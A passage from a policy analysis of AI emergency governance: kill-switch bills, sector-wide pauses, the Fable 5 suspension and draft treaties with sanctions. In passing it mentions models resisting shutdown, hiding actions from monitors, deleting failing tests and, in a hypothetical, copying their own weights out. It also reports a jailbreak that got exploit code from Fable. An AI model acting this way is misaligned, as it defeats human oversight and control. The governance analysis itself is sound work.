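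The Kill Switch Act applies only after an incident, but its thresholds are low, at ten deaths or $100 million in damage from conduct that nobody intended. It also covers incidents that cause no harm, such as a model resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. Read literally, that last category includes a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate.

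The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill wouldn't have covered it, and the government could reply that the attack took place outside the test. The bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may explain the gap. Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor, still cited the attack as a reason to pass the bill, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

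The strongest power in Anthropic's draft federal bill applies only to risks above the much higher threshold of a catastrophic failure. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, also started at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

### How much of the sector each design covers

Most of the American proposals would stop one company's model. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary can give orders only to the company "at issue", so a rival could keep running a nearly identical model. Anthropic's draft also works model by model. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, from Tom's Hardware, describes periodic checks by independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay. These checks might show that several companies share a fault, but the government would still have to justify blocking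 each model separately.

The three congressional proposals for blocking dangerous models that Hashim and colleagues described in December would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ in how easily it could act against the whole sector:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version relied on independent audits and transparency reports, in the Washington Examiner's account, which could reveal a common fault without obliging anyone to fix it.
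- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. After an accident, the regulator could hold up every approval until it knew the cause. That would halt new releases across the sector, though not the models already in use.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could start checking every developer the day after an accident. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start.

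The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply to every developer too, but it would begin without any accident.

Ortega's design covers the whole sector without halting it. In his example, an attacker uses a model to write deceptive emails to power-grid staff. The developer notifies the agency after six hours, and the agency warns the grid operator. On day 20 the agency begins to investigate and finds that the attacker used a new trick to get past the model's filter. It then requires all developers to test their models against similar tricks before release, and tells those that had overlooked this kind of attack to start checking for it.

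| Design | Trigger | Who decides | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing, compulsory version | A model fails tests for dangerous capabilities | A regulator, advised by an auditor | All developers with similar models |
| Ortega's incident regime | An event that weakens a company's safety claims | A government agency | Containment at one company, fixes at all relevant ones |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident outside testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | One company |
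| Anthropic's draft bill | A foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe | A court, at the government's request | One model |
| FRONTIER Act | A dangerous model | Commerce Department regulator | One model |
| MONITOR Act | The release of any advanced model | Commerce Department regulator | Potentially all new releases |
| SAFE AI Act | A dangerous model, or capabilities growing too fast | Commerce Department regulator | Potentially all developers |

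### Who orders the halt and who investigates

A halt doesn't necessarily need a law. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers sign a contract to pause, with financial penalties for breaking it.
- Developers all hire the same auditor, which tells everyone to pause if one model fails.
- The law requires developers to pause, and a regulator enforces it.

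In 2023 they thought the shared auditor was the best option that companies might realistically accept, with a legal requirement to follow eventually. Since then, the voluntary version has come to look even weaker. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning that one company gains little by stopping alone. Eight of the 20 companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks hadn't done so. Companies that break a promise to publish a document are unlikely to suspend their main product because a rival's model failed a test.

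The drafts differ on who can order a pause. The Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order one without going to court, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. This is fast, but all three are political appointees. Anthropic's draft would require an order from a judge, who might take days to decide but is much harder for the White House to pressure. The company has defended that preference in negotiations over a separate bill. Senators were close to agreeing on that bill when Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to block models, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close*, which relies on unnamed sources.

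OpenAI's proposal is weaker because its evaluator couldn't block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes.

An order to halt is of little use if nobody finds the fault. The Kill Switch Act requires officials to verify that the company has obeyed it, but not to find out what went wrong. Ortega would give the agency access to the model, its records and some of its internal workings. Zhang and colleagues recommend "blameless" investigations, which look for failures without trying to punish anyone, because the people closest to an accident are then more likely to be honest. This approach is hard to combine with prison for executives unless prosecutors have to build their case separately.

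### What stops and when it can restart

Alaga and Schuett propose that developers stop training the dangerous model and similar ones, releasing them, giving customers full access to similar models already in use, and publishing related research. They are less sure about stopping the research itself, though if it continues, companies could save up new techniques during the pause and apply them all at once afterwards, which might produce a sudden jump in capabilities.

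The Kill Switch Act mostly covers models in use. Its listed actions include cutting off users and shutting a model down, but not halting the training of a successor. It also directs officials to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. These could matter a great deal to a hospital that depends on the model.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that before a restart, the model be given harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. The Kill Switch Act sets no standard for restarting, so a company under an order wouldn't know what it had to prove.

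The bill is clearer about appeals. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as denied. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it. Asking the Secretary to reconsider doesn't suspend the order. That is sensible if the model is dangerous, but a company that is right to object could lose weeks of business before a court overturns the order.

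### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Even without these laws, the US government has forced a company to withdraw a frontier model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos was for selected cybersecurity partners. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny access to both to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone that night.

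The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method revealed only minor flaws that were already known. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that every other model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

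The order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule cited in the letter covers military-intelligence uses in specified countries, such as Russia and China, whereas the order covered foreigners from everywhere. It also isn't clear that Anthropic exports anything when someone abroad queries the model, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A former Commerce adviser thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict ordinary access at all, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' legal basis for ban on Anthropic's most powerful models*.

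Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, a week after a company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but no court had ordered it to. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls.

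OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was restricted in a similar but milder way. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners. Fortune reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary and said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. President Trump had signed an executive order that month under which companies could volunteer to show the government new models up to 30 days before wider release. OpenAI then set the general release for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*), so the restriction lasted about two weeks.

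These cases show that a stop order can work within hours when a company runs the model on its own servers and is willing to obey. The Fable order was a poor safety review. If Anthropic's tests were right, several other companies offered models with the same capability, so withdrawing Fable alone protected almost nobody. If the capability was dangerous, the government should have checked all of those models. Anthropic itself said on the day of the order that it supports a legal power to block unsafe models, provided the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

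### Sixty days under two designs

Suppose developer A finds on day 0 that its model, while running a customer's network, has copied its own weights to an outside server. Nobody is hurt. Developer B uses the same containment software, and developer C has a similar model with better containment.

Under the Kill Switch Act, A has to report the incident by day 15 and does so that day. The Secretary orders a shutdown on day 17. A asks for reconsideration on day 19 and gets no reply, which counts as a refusal on day 24. By day 60, A's model has been off for 43 days, while B has kept running with the same containment flaw. The bill doesn't require anyone to warn B, and it exempts A's confidential report from freedom of information laws.

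If A ignored the order, it could owe up to $20 million a day, for a total of up to $860 million by day 60. That would ruin a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest the bill covers. But the maximum fine comes to $7.3 billion a year, and developers of the most popular models could earn more than that from them. For those developers, the greater threat is that the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce the order, because defying a judge carries much worse penalties.

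The compulsory version of coordinated pausing starts when a model fails a test. Suppose an auditor tests A's model after the escape and it fails on day 3. A pauses, the regulator alerts the others, and B and C suspend their similar models on day 4. Alaga and Schuett set no deadlines, so the remaining dates are guesses. C shows on day 12 that its model doesn't have the flaw and restarts it. B finds the flaw in its own model, fixes it and restarts on day 30. A is still working on its model on day 60.

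This version closes the hole at B, but C has lost eight days for nothing. If C's revenue is $30 billion a year, those days cost it about $660 million. If an escape from C could do $100 billion of damage, stopping C is worth that cost only if the chance of such an escape during the eight days was more than about 1 in 150. Revenue is a crude measure of what society loses, but the chance would usually be much smaller than 1 in 150. The regulator would do better to tell B and C about the flaw on day 3, give them two days to check for it, and suspend only a company that had the flaw or couldn't rule it out.

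### Stopping companies that did nothing wrong

Developer C could fairly complain that it is being punished for A's mistake. The best reply is that a halt is a precaution rather than a punishment, just as engineers may close other bridges of the same design after one collapses. But each bridge should reopen once engineers find it sound, even if the first is still in ruins, and a good law would likewise let each company restart separately. It would also be unfair to make C pass the harder tests that Alaga and Schuett have in mind for restarting, since its model never failed the easier ones.

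Halting the whole sector may also make companies more willing to report problems. A company that has to stop alone after reporting a problem loses customers to its rivals, and it loses less if they have to stop too. But the rivals then have a reason to want the company to keep quiet, and so might an auditor that they all pay.

Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading company could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and that a company that has fallen behind could do so to catch up. They recommend open testing and protection for whistleblowers. A simpler safeguard would be to require an independent evaluator to reproduce any problem a company reports before other companies have to stop.

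### Competition law and favouritism

Competitors who agree to stop selling a product can break competition law even if their motives are good. Alaga and Schuett point to Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and section 1 of the US Sherman Act, and warn that American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. Companies could reduce the risk by making separate promises, or by having an auditor relay warnings so that they never discuss their plans with each other. A pause that the government orders under a statute mostly avoids the problem, because the companies haven't agreed to anything. A voluntary scheme would probably need an exemption from Congress, which should cover only safety pauses.

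Officials could also use a halt to help a company they like. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was already in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order against it. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later weaken the case that the government was simply punishing Anthropic. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order three days after launching. According to S&P Global, the Commerce official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to.

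A sector-wide review is less open to this abuse than a stop order against one company, because officials have to ask every company the same questions. Officials could still cheat when deciding which models count as "similar", a term Alaga and Schuett leave undefined. The regulator should have to publish its criteria before an accident, when nobody knows which company the criteria will hurt.

### Developers abroad and models already released

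An American halt doesn't bind developers in China, who could catch up while it lasts. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that this worry was overblown, because pauses would be short, Chinese companies were behind and US export controls limited their supply of chips. Their argument is less convincing now. In Anthropic's tests, one of the models that matched Fable's exploit code was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A 60-day halt would use up two-thirds of a three-month lead over a foreign rival.

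Short reviews that don't stop all work would reduce that lead much less. China could also run its own review. Zhang and colleagues note that the country's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidelines divide the response to an AI emergency into preparation, monitoring, rescue and recovery. For the rescue phase, Zhang and colleagues propose suspending both public and internal access to critically dangerous models, which would cover a developer's private use of its own systems.

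The paper also recommends that China require developers to say in advance what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. China already requires security assessments before many models are released to the public, but these mainly cover content and ordinary security. Neither the current rules nor the proposal would require a Chinese company to stop because of an accident at another company, whether in China or in California.

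American halts also affect foreign customers. After the Fable order, some European lawmakers complained that Washington had a "kill switch" over technology they used, and said the EU needed its own AI. If the EU builds it, more frontier models will be outside the reach of American regulators. Giving allied governments notice of a halt and a say in when the model returns might reduce the EU's incentive to build its own.

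Downloaded models are an even harder problem, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Ortega leaves these models for later research, and Alaga and Schuett ask participating developers not to publish the weights of frontier models. The Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so it might not cover a developer that only publishes weights.

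A government could still order cloud companies to stop running a dangerous open model, which would cut off most people who lack their own powerful chips. China took a related step in early 2026, when regulators restricted the use of OpenClaw in government agencies and state-owned companies. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that China's cybersecurity authorities warned might delete users' emails and other important data. Such restrictions protect careful users from a faulty program, but they don't stop a criminal who has a private copy of a dangerous model and enough chips to run it. Only a check before the weights are published would help against that person, and the MONITOR Act comes closest among the American proposals to requiring one.

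## Draft treaties and laws for sanctioning jurisdictions

A government can halt its own developers, but to stop one abroad it has to put pressure on another government. Researchers have drafted treaties that would organise this pressure, and one US senator has included a version of it in a bill. All of these proposals would allow penalties before a catastrophic failure occurs, but they differ on what a country must do to be penalised and how severe the penalties should be.

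### What counts as a violation

A country can conduct dangerous AI development itself, for example in a military laboratory. It can permit a company to do so, either knowingly or because its laws don't forbid it. It can also refuse inspections.

Governments that permit a dangerous project can differ greatly in how much they are to blame. One that supplies cheap electricity to a project it knows to be dangerous is nearly as responsible as one that runs the project. Another may have no idea what a foreign company is doing in a data centre on its territory. Criminal law would distinguish the government that knew from the one that didn't through its fault requirement, but most of the drafts treat them alike.

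Refusing inspection is the easiest violation to prove, but it is weak evidence of danger because the country may be hiding something else. Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors for years, and after the US-led invasion in 2003, search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

### A coalition led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the most detailed design, a draft treaty of 15 articles. The US and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, though countries could keep using the models they already have. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction.

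The limits depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model:

- The agreement bans training with more than 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros).
- For models that already exist, it bans further training with more than 10²³ operations.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, inspectors from both the US and China must approve the training in writing, and developers can use only techniques on an approved list.
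- Below 10²², nobody needs permission.

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Any larger cluster would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. The ban is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many operations to train as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

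The drafts would also restrict research into better training methods. Such research cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, training that takes 10²⁴ operations today could take less than 4 × 10²² in three years.

Countries outside the coalition would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. In a post about non-members, MIRI argues that this could work because few companies can make the chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. If the US, China and their close allies joined, other countries could hardly make competitive chips, and their existing chips would wear out. Members would also ban AI services from non-members. Countries that joined would get access to the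 coalition's computers for safe uses.

Taiwan poses a difficulty because China claims it as part of its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear power. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it accepts inspections through an agreement with the US and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

If one member suspects another of cheating, Article XI gives the accused country 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The complaint can then go to the Executive Council. If the Council orders an inspection, the country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions" under Article XII.

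Protective actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Before taking one, a member needs credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, and the agreement presumes this of anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacking member must publish its reasons, targets and conditions for stopping, and can't use the action to seize territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

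A member can leave with 12 months' notice, but it has to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the other members can still attack it.

The Executive Council would start with two members, the US and China, and could act only when both agreed. It could therefore punish almost any country except the two best able to build superintelligence. If China discovered a secret American project, the US could block a finding against itself. The agreement lets any member take protective actions without asking the Council first, but a strike on another nuclear power's data centres could start a war.

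### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, proposes an agreement that could start without either superpower. It argues that countries with no chance of winning a race to superintelligence would be at the winner's mercy, so they have good reason to stop anyone from building it. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. On 2025 figures, the European Union and India together would just meet both thresholds.

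Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. As a country pursued more dangerous research outside the inspection system, members would tighten the export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cut it off from their economies altogether. In extreme cases they would claim a right to self-defence. The agreement would fix the red lines and penalties in advance, and all members would act together so that the target couldn't single one out for retaliation.

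Fixed penalties make the threat more credible, as a law that triggers sanctions automatically would. The US could still offer one member a trade deal, or threaten to stop protecting it militarily, and each defection would make the sanctions more expensive for the remaining members. A coalition of the minimum size would also be trying to isolate two countries whose combined economy is about twice the size of its own.

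The coalition's best sanction would be to withhold ASML's machines, which it could do if the Netherlands joined. This would be much narrower than a full embargo, but it could slow the production of the chips both superpowers want. The coalition would need to act early, because the middle-power proposal acknowledges that a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach may put up with even complete isolation.

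### Certifying countries

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a milder system, modelled on the bodies that set international standards for aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering. An International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and audit whether each country's regulation met them. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, includes among these standards a commitment to ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries. Another could be a ban on exporting specialised chips to those countries.

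A country that failed its audit would lose part of its export market and perhaps its supply of chips. A certified country that kept trading with it would risk losing its own certificate, which would reduce the usual temptation to leave the cost of sanctions to others.

The system punishes weak regulation, so a country could lose market access without hosting any dangerous project. A country could also pass its audit while its army trained a model far above the limits, because the system covers only civilian AI. The import ban is too broad, since cars, phones and hospital scanners now contain AI. Banning all of them could turn a dispute over a few data centres into a general trade war. A ban limited to frontier models and the services that run on them would be more proportionate.

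The threat would work best against small economies. Certified countries could easily do without AI products from most of the world, but if the US failed its audit, they would have to stop buying from most of the leading developers.

### The export clause in the Data Center Moratorium bill

A country with control over chips can set a similar test by itself. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) proposes to stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the US until Congress passes a list of protections. Section 4 would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws.

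Only part of that test concerns safety. A country's laws would have to require government approval of AI products before their release, but they would also have to prevent job losses from AI and share its profits with the public. New data centres couldn't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and local communities would need the power to reject them. A country with strict safety tests could therefore lose its chips for subsidising a data centre.

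The export ban would start the day the bill became law. The US itself wouldn't have the required laws yet, since the moratorium is meant to make Congress pass them, and probably no other country would either. Nearly the whole world would lose access to American AI hardware at once. The bill also has no procedure for deciding which foreign laws are comparable.

The clause makes more sense as a way to keep companies from moving data centres abroad during the moratorium. To encourage safety laws in other countries, Congress would do better to limit the list to safety and set a deadline a year or two away, so that governments could comply before the penalty took effect.

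### Two treaties without sanctions

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) set the 10²⁴ limit that MIRI later adopted. The treaty would also forbid countries from possessing or using models above the limit, which would outlaw many of the models people use today. Countries would have to regulate AI systems above 10²¹ operations and report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council. They would settle disputes by negotiation and hold further talks to create an enforcement agency.

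*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a conditional treaty that would let developers keep developing models as long as the models passed certain checks. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test models above it during development. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the country would have to make the developer pause. This is fairer to careful developers than a flat cap, but it relies on tests that can't yet certify a model as safe. A government could also press its own institute to approve a favoured company's models.

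Neither treaty sets a penalty for a country that breaks its promises. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found treaties more effective when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement mechanisms. They consider trade a promising incentive, but the provisions they recommend include no sanctions.

| Design | Violation | Heaviest penalty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | Training above the limits or permitting it; for members, also refusing inspection | Military strikes | US–China council, or any member that takes protective actions |
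| Middle-power coalition | Dangerous research outside the inspection system | Economic isolation; force in extreme cases | All members, under red lines fixed in advance |
| Certification | Regulation below the international standard | Ban on trade in AI goods and chips | An international audit body |
| Data Center Moratorium bill | No laws comparable to those the bill demands | Ban on exports of AI hardware | US Commerce Department |
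| Compute-cap treaty | Developing, possessing or using AI above 10²⁴ operations | None fixed | Negotiation; reports go to the Security Council |
| Conditional treaty | Failing to pause a model that poses an unacceptable risk | None fixed | AI safety institutes judge the risk |

### A prohibited training run in a non-member country

Suppose a company in a country outside the coalition proposed in MIRI's draft agreement has 5,000 H100 chips, worth about $156 million at 2025 prices. It starts a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the agreement's limit. At half the chips' top speed, the run takes about 94 days and passes the limit on day 5. The agreement sets no timetable for non-members, so any later dates are guesses.

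The site uses around 7 megawatts of electricity, enough for several thousand homes but not unusual for a data centre. On day 20 an engineer at the company contacts the coalition, which offers whistleblowers protection and asylum. Satellite images show new cooling equipment where the engineer said it would be.

The coalition still has to work out what the chips are doing and who is responsible. Satellite data can't show whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one, so the evidence is mainly the engineer's account. Investigators trace the money to an investor in a member country, which has to stop the payments because members may not let their citizens fund banned research anywhere. By day 30 the coalition is fairly sure about the training run but doesn't know whether the host government was aware of it. The agreement allows protective actions whether or not the government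 knew.

Article XI's deadlines protect only members, but the US and China still give the host five days to explain. On day 35, the host replies that the company is building a medical model and that foreign inspectors aren't welcome. As a non-member, it has no duty to admit them. The explanation could be true, but the coalition can exempt medical AI from the training limit only for members.

On day 40, members freeze the company's assets, refuse visas to the host country's officials and restrict trade. They can't threaten to stop selling chips to the host because they already stopped when the agreement took effect. This weakens the design because a country that has already suffered the most relevant penalty has less to lose by allowing a banned project. The coalition would have more leverage if it sold non-members a limited number of chips for monitored sites and stopped sales after a violation.

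The new sanctions have only 54 days to change the government's mind. As the end of the run approaches, the coalition has to let it finish or attack it. Article XII lets members skip gentler measures when time is short, and most training runs last only weeks or months, so force could become the usual response even though the article describes it as a last resort. A cyberattack might ruin the run without killing anyone, while an air strike would be more certain to stop it but could kill the staff. After the run finishes, the company can copy the model to another country within hours, and destroying the chips won't remove it.

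The danger might also be modest. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Better methods would make a new model trained with the same compute far more capable, but many governments would doubt that it justified an air strike.

### Which economic penalties are lawful

A country can usually refuse to sell chips, issue visas or give aid, because it has no general duty to do these things unless it has promised to in a treaty. Breaking a trade agreement or freezing a foreign central bank's reserves normally needs a legal justification. One possible justification is that the act is a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal response to the other country's earlier breach of international law. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must end when the other country complies and can't involve force.

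A treaty binds only the countries that join it, so a non-member that hosts an oversized training run has not violated it. The coalition could instead rely on every state's general duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm foreign states. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that damaged British warships, because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. That precedent would be useful after an AI had escaped and caused damage abroad, but it is much weaker while a model is still in training and has hurt nobody. Countermeasures are therefore easiest to justify against members that violate the treaty, but many of the most worrying countries may never join.

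The UN Security Council can avoid this problem. If it finds a threat to peace, it can order every country to impose sanctions, even if the target has broken no treaty. It did this after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, although North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the NPT. But the US, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto sanctions on themselves or on any country they want to protect. The US and China, which have most of the frontier developers, are therefore safe from Council sanctions. A deal between them would make their vetoes less likely, but Russia could still veto sanctions on a friendly government.

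World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid export bans and discrimination between members. Their security exception covers wartime and any other "emergency in international relations". The US maintains that each government can decide for itself when the exception applies, but in 2022 WTO panels rejected its use of the exception for steel and aluminium tariffs. The exception might cover a chip ban on a country about to train a dangerous model, but it almost certainly wouldn't cover a ban on a friendly country whose data centres don't create union jobs.

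In practice, WTO rules would do little to stop either ban. The WTO's appeals body hasn't functioned since 2019 because the US has blocked the appointment of new judges, so a government that loses a case can appeal and leave it unresolved.

### Whether a training run can justify an attack

The UN Charter forbids force unless the Security Council authorises it or a country is defending itself against an armed attack. Scher and colleagues rely on the right to self-defence in Article 51 and argue that the speed and scale of the threat may require countries to strike first. The middle-power coalition would treat extremely dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack.

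Many lawyers consider a first strike lawful when an attack is imminent and there is no other way to prevent it. A training run fits this standard poorly, since the developer may not intend to harm anyone and the finished model may be harmless. Treaty members can't fix this by agreeing on a new definition among themselves, because the non-member hasn't consented and the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties.

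The drafters have a serious argument that the last chance to act may come before any attack is visible. If a superintelligent model could kill everyone soon after training, it would be absurd to wait for the attack to begin. But they would need evidence that a particular training run was the last chance to act. Scher and colleagues defend their low training limit by arguing that nobody can predict a model's abilities in advance. That uncertainty is a good reason for a cautious limit, but it also makes an imminent attack hard to prove.

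They cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment and the Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025. They acknowledge that precedents show such measures are feasible but don't prove that they work. Precedents don't make the measures legal either. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders, acknowledges that its drafters aren't well versed in international law.

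They have a better answer to the charge that the agreement would encourage war. Governments that feared superintelligence would consider attacking projects to build it even without an agreement, and with clear rules everyone would know which activities could provoke an attack. MIRI's *Summary* describes the aim as averting military conflict by offering alternatives, such as inspections and a way to settle disputes. The rules could still make attacks more likely, because a country will be less afraid to strike if the other members have promised not to retaliate.

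### Rules written by the countries that lead in AI

Under MIRI's agreement, the US and China would decide what every other country could train. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that it reflects where power already lies, and that a small council can act quickly and could admit more members later. The agreement is also fairer than the NPT in one respect, because the US and China would accept the same training limits as everyone else, whereas the NPT let five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

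The version on the book's website has a council of 15, with five seats for the Security Council's permanent members and ten for elected countries. The council makes most decisions by majority vote, and no member has a veto. Smaller countries would find this easier to accept, but a majority could order an inspection in the US or China, so neither is likely to agree to it.

The agreement would also give governments considerable power over their own citizens, including the power to interview AI researchers, track their employment and place auditors in their organisations. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present race is more dangerous because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its owners can control it, but less so if it is decades away.

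Certification could also favour rich countries. The leading countries would probably base the standards on tests their own companies already run, and a poorer country might fail its audit because it couldn't afford inspectors. Funding those inspectors would cost little compared with the benefit of wider membership.

### Civilian harm and commercial motives

Chip bans mainly hurt people who want to train or run large models, though hospitals and universities would also lose access to new hardware. Full economic isolation hurts nearly everyone, and the UN embargo on Iraq in the 1990s impoverished ordinary people while Saddam Hussein stayed in power. An agreement that allowed such measures would need exemptions for food and medicine and regular reviews of whether the sanctions were still justified. Under MIRI's text, members taking protective actions are to limit harm to civilians "wherever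 practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves much to the attacker's judgment.

A government that wants to hold back a foreign AI industry can call its sanctions a safety measure. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, mainly for military reasons, so Chinese officials would have reason to doubt that a new restriction was about safety. A compute limit offers some protection against this misuse because inspectors can count chips and check how developers use them. Terms such as "unacceptable risk" and "comparable laws" leave much more room for bias.

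The limit also has to bind the country that imposes the sanctions. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the U.S. and China could make a workable deal without trust if they agreed on warning signs and enforceable brakes. MIRI's agreement would similarly give each country its own verification effort and access to all the coalition's data.

Political interest in a deal grew in 2026. In June, Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) argued that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) reported that Sanders had urged President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said that concern about catastrophic risks had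 put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's September meeting with President Xi. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts described AI as a shared risk but expected competition to continue. While that competition lasts, China will see American sanctions on a Chinese training run as an attempt to win the race, especially if American companies are training larger models at the same time.

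## What happened when executives were prosecuted in other dangerous industries

The laws that would send AI executives to prison are still drafts, but prosecutors have pursued business leaders and managers after fatal disasters in food, mining, nuclear power, oil drilling and aviation. Of five well-known cases, prosecutors lost or abandoned three and won two, and neither win required proof that the defendant had killed anyone.

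### Convictions for fraud and broken safety rules

In 2009 US authorities traced a nationwide salmonella outbreak to a Peanut Corporation of America plant in Georgia. The outbreak caused 714 known illnesses. Health officials estimated the true number at more than 22,000, including nine deaths, according to the Justice Department's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*. The company's president, Stewart Parnell, got 28 years in prison. His brother Michael, who managed sales to Kellogg's, got 20 years, and the plant's quality manager, Mary Wilkerson, got five.

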